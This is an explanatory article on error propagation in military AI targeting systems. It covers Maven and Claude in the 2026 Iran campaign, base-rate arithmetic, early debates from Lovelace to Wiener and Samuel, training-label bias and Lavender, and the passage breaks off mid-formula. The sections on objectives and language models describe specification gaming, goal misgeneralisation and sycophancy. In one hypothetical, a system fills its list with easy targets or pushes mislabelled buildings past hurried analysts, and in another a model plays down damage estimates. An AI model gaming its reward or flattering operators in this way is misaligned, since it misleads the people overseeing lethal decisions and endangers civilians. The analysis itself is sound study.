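# Reliability and error propagation in military decision-support AI

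## What military decision-support AI does and what counts as an error

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people assessments or recommendations, formally leaving the decision to them. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Newer versions contain artificial intelligence (AI), and their most dangerous use is in targeting, which means finding people, vehicles and buildings to attack, choosing the weapon and checking the result. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), the software can flag information such as a convoy in a video feed, make forecasts such as where enemy troops will move, and recommend actions.

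An autonomous weapon, by contrast, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has switched it on. Some classifications include landmines. For Blanchard and Bruun, a key difference is that forces use an autonomous weapon only while carrying out an attack, whereas staffs use decision-support systems in several phases of targeting, including the earlier work of choosing targets. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier can fire at once, but if a decision-support system makes the same mistake, someone still has to act on it. In practice the two can be hard to distinguish, because an officer who approves every recommendation adds little to the software's output.

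In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that recommends targets. They think the omission rests on a mistaken assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact.

### The targeting chain

Military doctrines divide targeting in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, developing targets and matching weapons to them, carrying out the attack, and assessing it. Tracing an error through the software requires dividing the process into smaller steps.

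The chain begins with a sensor or a record. A sensor, such as a drone camera, radar or radio receiver, supplies fresh data. A record is an entry that somebody made earlier, perhaps years earlier, in an intelligence database. Both describe something at a particular place and time. The time matters because an outdated record appears to have led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

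Detection takes in images or signals and outputs labelled objects. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes this stage in the US system. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. An analyst can confirm or reject the label at this point. Later stages work mainly with the label and location, and return to the image only if someone asks for it.

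Fusion combines detections with other data, such as intercepted calls, database entries and social media posts, into one map. To place a vehicle from a satellite image and a voice from an intercepted call at the same point, the software or an analyst must first conclude that they belong together. That conclusion can be wrong even when both inputs are correct.

The next step, target nomination, turns the map into a list. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's worked example, analysts receive a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and a collateral damage estimate (a forecast of harm to nearby civilians and civilian buildings) for each entry. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains that staff also keep "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. The quality of a nomination therefore depends on both the target records and the no-strike lists.

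The strike-options stage takes a chosen target and produces pairings of an aircraft or launcher with a munition. Users of the US system can compare options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Choices at this stage can also require changes to earlier results. In the Rosen and Anderson-Samways example, the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already nearby, and the one available munition has a larger blast radius, so the damage estimate has to change.

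At the approval stage, a commander receives the whole package, along with a military lawyer's advice, and either gives the order or refuses. US policy requires humans to select all targets, but the commander is working from a short summary of material that several programs and people have already filtered. The best-known hazard at this stage is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

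After the strike, damage assessment uses new images and reports to reach a verdict, for example that the target needs a second attack. That verdict feeds into the next round of targeting, so an error in it becomes a wrong record at the start of that round. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the US system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

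### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System (Maven) is the US military's main AI-assisted platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video, because drones were recording more than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests, and the data-analytics company Palantir took over. According to DefenseScoop (2026), a trade news site, Maven has since gone from spotting objects to tracking targets and recommending available weapons. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

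According to CSIS, an Army corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison covers output and staffing, and CSIS gives no count of wrong targets.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Pentagon official James Mazol put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, as Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. NATO's version reached full operational capability in June 2026, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

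The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* says the AI helped generate "around 1,000 prioritized targets" that day. The military's count of targets struck was more than 1,000, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), which drew on US fact sheets and unit statements. The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* is the original report on targets the software suggested, and in it two unnamed people familiar with the system spoke of "hundreds" during the planning of the attack. The Decoder repeats the Post's "hundreds" later in its article, so its figure of 1,000 probably merges the two counts. None of these accounts gives the most useful figure, the number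 of suggestions that officers rejected.

The total for the campaign is firmer. The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 8 April that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Some 4,000 of these were "dynamic" targets, which appeared when aircraft were already in the air, so staff had to run the chain in minutes or hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later told Congress that there had been over 13,500 strikes, but one target can take several strikes (Cooper (2026), in *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that Maven had helped to strike the 13,000 targets, but he did not say how much it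 helped with each. The total includes any targets that US forces hit by mistake.

A large language model is an AI model trained on text that can summarise, answer questions and plan in ordinary language. During the campaign Maven ran one called Claude, from the US company Anthropic, and accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Post's sources said that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to Defense One, Claude was an add-on that helped to coordinate Maven's other parts and served as an interface but did not itself recommend targets, and Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) quotes a Central Command spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, as saying that AI tools screened incoming data and generated "points of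 interest" but did not make targeting decisions.

A former chief technology officer for Maven, whom CSIS cites, said that language models can take in thousands of detections from computer-vision models and find patterns in them over time. A user could fairly describe the resulting list as the language model's suggestions, even though that model did not detect any of the objects in the images. It is uncertain how much of this work Claude did. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon moved Maven to other models after a contract dispute with Anthropic, and that users now have versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Any test of how Claude behaved inside Maven would need to be repeated for its replacements.

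### Three kinds of software, three kinds of mistake

Wood and colleagues want people to stop arguing about military "AI" in general, because a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. They are right, at least for criticisms about errors.

In rule-based software, programmers write out the steps. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always produces the same output, so a mistake in the formula will produce the same wrong answer every time, and a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it.

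To build a recognition model, developers collect images and label each one, for example as "military vehicle". A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. No one writes a rule describing what a tank looks like. The model's errors are measured as a rate, such as mistakes per thousand images, which changes with weather, terrain and camera angle. Most such models also assign one of their known labels to an object that was absent from the training data.

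Large language models accept almost any question and can return almost any text, so testers cannot list the possible outputs in advance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that these models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of sycophancy, a tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. For example, a model might play down a damage estimate that would complicate the mission. They base this warning on experiments with commercial models and cite no military case.

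A single strike proposal can depend on a vision model that labels a vehicle, a language model that summarises the reports about it, and an ordinary calculation of distance and fuel that ranks the available aircraft. If the proposal is wrong, the remedy depends on where the mistake arose. A labelling error calls for new training images, a summary error for a check against the sources, and a calculation error for a corrected formula.

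### The vocabulary of error

The examples below concern an imaginary model that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A defect in a system's specification (the statement of what it should do), data, model or code, whether or not it has yet caused harm | The training images show no trucks under snow |
| Error | A wrong output or a wrong internal value at some stage | In January the model labels a snow-covered timber truck "launcher" |
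| Failure | An error that reaches the decision or action the system serves | A commander orders a strike on the timber truck |
| False alarm | Flagging something that is not a target | The model flags a length of sewer pipe on a trailer |
| Miss | Failing to flag something that is a target | A launcher under a camouflage net gets no box |
| Base rate | The share of true cases in the population being searched | 100 of the 10,000 large vehicles in a province are launchers, or 1% |
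| Confidence score | The number a model attaches to an output to say how likely it is to be right | "Launcher, 0.90" |
| Calibration | The match between confidence scores and how often outputs are in fact right | Of 100 detections with a score of 0.90, about 90 are launchers |
| Distribution shift | A difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use | A model trained on desert images searches a forest |

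A flaw can go unnoticed for years if it causes errors only in snow. An error may not lead to a failure, because an analyst may look at the misclassified image and recognise a timber truck. Error propagation is the passing of an error from the stage where it arises to later stages. Errors can also occur without any flaw that an engineer could remove, because some images are too blurred for anyone to tell what they show.

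Analysts are more likely to notice false alarms than misses. A false alarm puts a box on the screen, where somebody may question it, while a miss leaves the area unmarked, so nobody has a reason to check it. A unit that counts only the mistakes its analysts catch will therefore undercount misses.

### Accurate on average, unreliable in use

Suppose the imaginary model flags 95% of launchers and correctly ignores 95% of other vehicles. Its accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is 95%. Now let it search the province in the table. It flags 95 of the 100 launchers. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 other vehicles, which makes 495 false alarms. Of 590 flagged vehicles only 95 are launchers, about one in six. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of real targets that the model flags and *f* the share of other objects that it flags, then

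share of flags that are right = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If the base rate were 50%, as in a test set with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, 95% of the same model's flags would be correct. Accuracy is also a poor guide here because a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate in this province.

Averages also hide differences between conditions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.90 and 900 prove correct, so its calibration looks perfect. Of those detections, 800 came from open desert, where 760 were right (95%), and 200 came from towns, where 140 were right (70%). An analyst who works on towns and trusts the score will see three times as many wrong detections as it implies, in the places where most civilians live. If the fighting moves into the towns, overall accuracy falls to 70% with no change to the software. CSET lists such changes of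 setting among the main ways these systems fail, and adds that they are hard to test for beforehand because combat data is scarce.

In engineering, reliability means doing the required job under real operating conditions. An average score on a test set measures reliability only if the test resembles those conditions. Even then, the average gives every mistake the same weight, so a false alarm over an empty field counts as much as one over a clinic.

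## What designers specify, and whether it limits the system

People often argue that a decision-support system can be no better than its designers. Some mean this as reassurance, because a system that does only what its designers specified cannot escape their control. Others mean it as a warning that the designers' mistakes will appear in the system. The argument is older than the electronic computer, and by 1960 its critics and defenders had identified most of its strengths and weaknesses.

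### Lovelace, Turing and Ashby

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything. "It can do whatever we know how to order ..." Later writers tend to quote only this line, but she also wrote that the engine could solve a formula nobody had solved before, provided somebody knew the series of operations. She hoped it would clear up astronomers' figures for the Moon's motion, where separate calculations agreed exactly on only about a third of some 295 coefficients. Such an engine would calculate more accurately than its designer, though only by methods that people already knew.

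Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could learn, but had not shown that one was impossible. He then addressed a variant of her objection, that a machine can never surprise us. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, mostly because he had predicted their behavior hastily. He thought the objection falsely assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. An analyst who sees a system's outputs but not its code faces much the same problem.

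Turing expected learning machines to widen this gap. The programmer of an ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Turing thought the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, but could still predict some of its behaviour.

In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, the English psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1952) linked this question to an old argument for the existence of God, which assumes that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. According to a later editor's summary in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, his answer was that a machine built to use information from its own experience can in time show more design than it started with. Its full designer is then the person who built it together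 with the environment it gets information from.

Ashby explained how this could work in a second paper, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), reprinted in the same chapter. He answered the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than its designer can. Ashby replied that medieval engineers could equally have argued that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet one stoker keeps a factory running, because his small effort in shoveling coal releases the much larger energy in it.

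A small choice can likewise set off a much larger one. Deciding which of two plumbers to call takes one bit, the information needed to pick between two equally likely options. If a secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, that selection takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

Ashby had built a machine called the Homeostat on this principle. It consisted of four connected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles left the centre, the machine changed its internal settings until the needles came back. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers and did not know which would work.

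### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, argued that machines can outdo their designers in some respects, which makes them dangerous as well as useful. He had weapons in mind, and he rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put into it. His evidence was checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

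Wiener thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a push-button war. The machines could not learn from real wars of that kind, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so designers would have to train the machines on a war game with rules for scoring. Wiener warned that if those rules do not match what the country really wants, a machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices every interest the country has, including its survival. For example, if a game awarded points for destroying enemy bases and deducted nothing for losing one's own cities, a very good player would discover how to trade the cities for the bases, though a mediocre one might never do so.

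Wiener also doubted that people could step in once such a machine was running. They might understand its methods in principle but need far longer to do so than the machine needs to act. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no feedback about his body's position. Similarly, a commander may have a working off switch but lack the information he needs to know when to use it.

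Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a well-known checkers program of this kind. His reply to Wiener appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its main passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* treats the reply as part of the computer industry's resistance to Wiener's warnings. Samuel remained critical. His draft review of an earlier Wiener paper (Samuel, 1981) called Wiener's later fears almost paranoid and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings".

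Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than their tone suggests. Samuel denied that a machine has purposes of its own, but the disaster Wiener described does not require it to have any. People chose the scoring system and wrote the rules that lead from it to the policy that wins on points. In the paper Samuel was reviewing, Wiener had described the dangers of the machine as those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel agreed on this point. They differed over how much harm a human mistake can do once a fast and skilful machine carries it out.

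### Four claims in one slogan

"A system can be no better than its designers" can mean at least four things:

- **Skill:** the system cannot perform a task better than its designers can.
- **Objective:** the system cannot aim at anything better than the goal its designers gave it.
- **Information:** the system cannot make distinctions that its data do not support.
- **Checking:** nobody can justifiably trust the system's answers beyond the designers' ability to check them.

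Only the claim about skill is plainly false. The others all need some correction, but they are stronger when applied to war than to checkers.

### Skill

The best early counterexample comes from Samuel himself. The program that Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described in 1959 looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. The score is a weighted sum,

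score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where each *x* measures some feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each *w* is the weight of that feature. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction that pushed the program towards a win, and an incomplete list of features that might matter. With one exception, he did not say how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad. He also refused to give the program standard openings. After 8 or 10 hours of machine time it could learn to play a better game than he could.

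Samuel's program beat him at checkers, but his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports that even a much improved version could not outplay masters. By the time Ashby's editor was preparing the collected papers, though, a program had beaten the world champion at backgammon.

Mathematics provides a stronger case because the answer can be new to everyone. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's May 2026 article *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* The model's designers did not know the answer, so they could not have built it into the model.

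Designers who write a learning procedure can reasonably take credit for the skill a system learns, but the system may still outperform them, as a chess pupil may beat her teacher. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey submitted in October 1960, Minsky accepted that a computer in a sense does only what people tell it to do, but added that they can tell it to search for a solution they do not know how to find.

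How well a targeting model's makers can read satellite images is poor evidence of whether the model is good, so a buyer has to measure its performance directly.

### Objective

Samuel's program also shows that the same learning can serve opposite objectives. Samuel made an exception for one feature, the piece advantage, which compares the number of the program's pieces with the opponent's. He told the program that having more pieces was better. He wrote that if this one sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. The experimenter has to fix the sign because it is part of the definition of the task.

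In Ashby's scheme, people also set the goal. He imagined a machine searching for a way to organise society, and gave it three conditions: fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week, and no family with less than £500 a year. The machine would stop at any arrangement that met all three, even a police state.

In a related fault, which AI researchers call specification gaming, a system scores well on the objective as written but fails to do what its designers wanted. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a hypothetical military example in which overseers accidentally reward a system during training for favouring low-value targets that are easy to confirm over high-value ones. They cite no army that has found this in service.

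In a hypothetical example, a system earns one point for each nomination that an analyst confirms. Analysts can confirm 90% of parked supply trucks but only 30% of suspected command posts, which are usually indoors. The commander values one command post as much as ten trucks.

| 100 nominations of | Confirmed | Points for the system | Value to the commander, in trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply trucks | 90 | 90 | 90 |
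| Command posts | 30 | 30 | 300 |

Training on these points will fill the list with trucks, even if the system has no intent to cheat. Every truck on the list may be real, and an evaluation based on the share of confirmed nominations would show an improvement from 30% to 90%.

Designers can give the system ten points for each command post that an analyst confirms. This works until the system learns that hurried analysts will confirm an ordinary office building if the summary calls it a command post. The designers can add a penalty for wrong confirmations, but then someone has to find out which ones were wrong. They must also decide how many trucks' worth of points to deduct for a damaged clinic. If they leave clinics out of the formula, the deduction is zero.

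A system's objective can be worse than the one its designers gave it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system rewarded for decisions that fit existing doctrine, which might do well in training and then badly against an enemy with irregular tactics. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the designers specify a sound goal but the system learns something that matches it only under the training conditions. A large language model's objective may also be better than the one specified, because the model has absorbed a great deal of ordinary human purpose from text. It might, for example, question an order to list "all vehicles near the front" if the list would include ambulances. But designers cannot count on that, and training on a badly chosen reward can undo it. The claim that the designers' specification limits the system therefore holds in a weaker form. People must supply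 the goal, directly or through the training material, and making the system more capable will not repair a bad one.

The goal is unusually hard to specify in war. No rule settles who is a "combatant" the way the rules of checkers settle who has won. Lawyers agree that a uniformed soldier on duty is a lawful target, but they disagree about when someone who drives, cooks or keeps accounts for an armed group becomes one. Designers still have to give the software a definition, usually in terms of something that sensors or databases can record.

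In Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, military technology writer Arthur Holland Michel cites reports on the war in Gaza that regularly changing one's phone number could count, along with other signs, towards classing a person as a combatant. But civilians in Gaza also change numbers often, because they lose their phones or military operations cut off their service. He adds that digging beside a road at night might look like planting a bomb, but road crews in some hot countries work at night because it is cooler.

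A model could match such a definition perfectly, and so score 100% on a test that uses the same definition, even if the definition picks out the wrong people. Two armies, or an army's lawyers and its intelligence staff, could start from different definitions and build equally accurate models that classify the same man differently. More training would not settle which model to use.

### Information

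Ashby's *What is an intelligent machine?* states that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. Holland Michel's example of an infrared satellite illustrates this limit. The satellite does not record colour, so if only colour distinguishes a civilian truck from a military one, no program given only the infrared image can tell them apart.

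The limit that data place on a system can be measured in bits. Suppose one of the 1,024 buildings in a town is a headquarters. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,024, or 10, bits of information. The available images and intercepted calls rule out all but eight buildings but don't distinguish among those eight, so they supply 7 bits and leave 3 missing. A poor program may not narrow the search to eight. The best possible program will, but it can then only guess among them and will be right one time in eight, however much computing power it uses. A confidence score of 0.90 for any one building would therefore be too high.

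This limit comes from the data, not from what the designers know. One way software can outperform its designers is by finding patterns in recordings that they may not have noticed. But designers and buyers choose which sensors and databases to connect, and those choices limit what the software can distinguish. An army can raise that limit by sending another drone to collect more data, but a better model won't help once the current one has used all the information in the existing images.

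Feedback is information too, and Turing saw how little of it rewards carry. If a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, he wrote, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Consider a system that learns from analysts who click "accept" or "reject". Each click carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if the two answers are equally likely. If analysts accept 95% of nominations, a click carries on average

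−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

A thousand clicks then provide at most about 290 bits of information, spread across every kind of target and terrain. Those bits record what analysts accepted, which may differ from what was there.

### Checking

Mathematicians who had not found OpenAI's disproof could still read it and test each step, so it did not depend on anyone's trust in the model. The Homeostat was even easier to check, since anyone could see whether its needles stood at the centre. In both cases, recognising a right answer was much easier than producing one, and the designers did not have to do the checking. The claim about checking should therefore be that justified trust is limited by whether anybody can check the answers in time, with the people and instruments available.

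Some military outputs pass this test. A second drone can look at a supposed launcher from closer up, and a technician can recompute whether an aircraft has enough fuel. Other outputs are much harder to check. A strike on a house may kill the man whom the software classed as a fighter and destroy the phone and papers that might have shown whether he was one. Images taken afterwards can confirm damage to the house but not what he was doing in the month before the strike. Nobody can confirm a forecast that a unit will attack the next day if the unit is bombed first.

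Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that people under time pressure find it hard to verify these recommendations independently. Wiener likewise worried about criticism that arrives only after the machine has acted. An investigation six months later may help the designers, but it comes too late to help the commander decide.

Missing outcomes also weaken any claim about a system's record. Suppose an army acts on 1,000 recommendations and later learns the truth about 200, of which 180 were right. It might report 90% accuracy. The true figure could be anywhere from 18% (180 in 1,000), if every unconfirmed recommendation was wrong, to 98% (980 in 1,000), if every one was right. The 90% figure holds only if the confirmed cases resemble the others, and they may well differ, because investigators can more easily confirm a destroyed tank than the identity of someone in a flat.

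The system's unconfirmed answers could all be right, but nobody would be entitled to rely on that, and developers would have no way to correct its mistakes.

### Does a system that follows its code ever fail?

Holland Michel reaches a conclusion about responsibility much like Samuel's reply to Wiener. He argues in Just Security that AI systems "do not fail", because a computer follows its algorithms and code unless someone has hacked it or it has a strictly technical malfunction. If software labels a child with a stick as an adult with a gun, and soldiers kill the child on its recommendation, then in his view the software did what its makers built it to do and the humans were at fault.

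His reason is partly legal. Armed forces accept that machines bear no responsibility under the laws of war, and he argues that a machine can neither apply the law nor break it. Someone must therefore be able to make the correct decision whatever the software recommends. That person needs to know the uncertainties in the data, the assumptions that turn data into a label such as "threat", and the biases that appear when conditions differ from those the designers expected. His example is a rule that marks any object approaching at more than 300 knots as a threat. The rule may work well enough until airliners share the sky, when the operator has to remember that a red marker means only that an object is approaching faster than 300 knots.

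The argument is useful because blaming the computer can make a foreseeable death sound like an accident, and it draws attention away from whoever chose the rule or sent the system into mixed airspace. But the claim that such systems do not fail goes too far. Engineers say that a bridge failed if it collapses in a gale, even though it obeyed the laws of physics and may have matched its drawings, because it did not carry the load it was built to carry. Similarly, a false label can be an error even if the system followed its code, and this label was false because the child was not holding a gun.

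Calling the output wrong does not move legal responsibility onto the machine. If a thermometer reads two degrees low, its reading is wrong, and the doctor who never had it tested is still answerable for the treatment. An army can say both that the software's output was wrong and that an officer should have caught the error, and it needs to say both if it wants to repair the software as well as discipline the officer.

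Holland Michel also concedes that human responsibility may be hard to pin down. The operator may have known nothing about a faulty statistical assumption. The designers may have legal protection, or the fault may never have come up in testing. He thinks the leaders who adopted the system would be unlikely to face a court martial. He calls the result an accountability gap and says it can occur even when the technology generally works very well. He thinks a military that claims to be right 99.9% of the time should still have to explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases. At that rate, a campaign of 13,000 targets, the size of the US campaign against Iran, would include 13 wrong ones.

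The phrase "built to do" describes a rule about 300 knots better than it describes a recognition model's response to a child with a stick. An investigator can trace the rule to a line of code and probably to the person who approved it. A recognition model has no such line, so the investigator has to look at its training examples. Holland Michel asks how many children with sticks those examples included, and there may have been none.

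## Errors that start in training data and labels

How a recognition model responds to a child with a stick depends on decisions people made before anyone used it. People collected and labelled the training examples. Developers may also have chosen a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for what they want to know. Once the model produces scores, someone sets the threshold, the score above which the system flags a person or object. Training cannot correct mistaken labels, because it rewards the model for matching the labels whether they are right or wrong.

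### From examples to flags

The images used to train a military system may not cover the region where it is later used. In February 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) asked 15 experts to work through hypothetical cases of military AI. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* describes one case in which weapons had to recognise arms depots and temporary command centres by features such as shape, layout and building materials. The experts warned that the software might misclassify buildings in a region whose architecture its developers had overlooked. Command centres were harder to recognise than depots because an ordinary building becomes a command centre only through its use. The software therefore also has to analyse how people move around the building, and it might classify a religious practice as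 enemy activity.

A model may also fail to detect people who are missing from its training data. If the training images include no wheelchair users, for example, a forecast of civilian harm may leave them out. SIPRI adds that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to 30% in a conflict. A hypothetical model that detects 95% of people without a disability and 60% of people with one would miss about 106 of every 1,000 people in peacetime. The same model would miss 155 at the wartime share.

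Protected emblems pose a similar problem. Under the laws of war, a red cross, red crescent or red crystal marks a hospital or ambulance that forces must not attack. A detector might find 98% of red crosses, 80% of red crescents and 10% of red crystals because its developers had far more pictures of crosses than of the other two. It would find 95.5% of the emblems in a test set of 900 crosses, 90 crescents and 10 crystals, but would miss one in five in a country whose ambulances all carry the red crescent.

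Errors can also come from the people who label the images. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), which concerns civilian AI, gives the example of annotators with vague guidelines who mark the phrase "queer pride" as inappropriate. An instruction to mark every "armed fighter" leaves similar room for judgement because, as Holland Michel points out in Just Security, farmers may carry guns to protect their livestock. Annotators' mistakes about the farmers partly cancel out when they are random, but if all the annotators mark farmers as fighters, the model learns to do the same.

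Some labels also come from software. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), semi-automated labels are especially likely to reinforce false patterns. This could happen in a military system if hurried analysts accepted a false alarm and developers then used the accepted flag as a training example.

Proxies matter most where fighters wear no uniform. SIPRI discusses prepaid phone cards and movement in armed groups as possible signs that someone is a fighter, but civilians in some communities commonly use prepaid phones, and men may carry weapons to a hunt or a festival. Armies used similar shortcuts before they had AI, including the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets (SIPRI, 2024).

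A proxy can also cause a system to undercount civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined an Israeli tool that tracked mobile phones to estimate the extent of evacuation from each of 620 blocks in Gaza. Many people could not charge their phones after the power supply failed, so a block full of civilians could look empty. The organisation also found data online that appeared to be related, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census, but it could not confirm how the military used the data.

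Raising the threshold for flagging someone as a fighter reduces false alarms and increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Data can show how many of each to expect, but somebody has to decide how many civilians it is acceptable to flag for each additional fighter identified.

### A small false-alarm rate in a large population

That number can be surprisingly large. Suppose 1,000,000 adults live in a territory and 2% of them, or 20,000, are fighters. A model finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 18,000 fighters and 9,800 of the other 980,000 adults, and the share of its flags that are wrong is

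9,800 / (18,000 + 9,800) ≈ 35%.

If developers can lower the false-alarm rate while still finding 90% of the fighters, the share falls quickly.

| False-alarm rate | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 0.2% | 18,000 | 1,960 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 5% |

Telling the last two models apart takes thousands of reliably labeled civilians because a sample of 1,000 would be expected to contain only one or two false alarms.

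The share of flags that are wrong depends partly on how many adults are fighters, which nobody knows exactly in a war. If 1% of one million adults are fighters, a model that detects 90% of them and has a 1% false-alarm rate makes 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

An error rate that testers measured at one threshold no longer applies once the threshold changes. Suppose a commander wants more targets and lowers that model's threshold in the original population. The model now finds 95% of the fighters but flags 3% of everyone else. The change adds 1,000 fighters and 19,600 other people to the list. About 61% of all flags are now wrong, including 95% of the new ones.

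### Lavender

The best-known military case of these problems is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war that began in October 2023. The officers said the army had relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

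The officers traced this to a change of policy. In earlier wars, Abraham writes, the army marked only senior commanders as targets to attack in their homes, and an officer checked the evidence on each one by hand. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target to attack in their home. A senior officer identified as B. said Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

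According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. It learned the characteristics of known operatives and looked for similar ones in the rest of the population. The data reportedly included communication patterns. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists other features that such a machine could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. The book does not name Lavender, so Lavender may not have used those features.

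Human Rights Watch identified Lavender's probable method from a 2023 lecture by Unit 8200's head of data science. He described a tool for "finding new terrorists", which the organisation believes was either Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, starts with a list of known or suspected militants and a much larger group of people without labels. The unlabelled group contains both civilians and undiscovered militants, so the software has no confirmed civilians to learn from.

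One standard way to turn resemblance into a probability is

probability of being a fighter = probability of being on the list / *c*,

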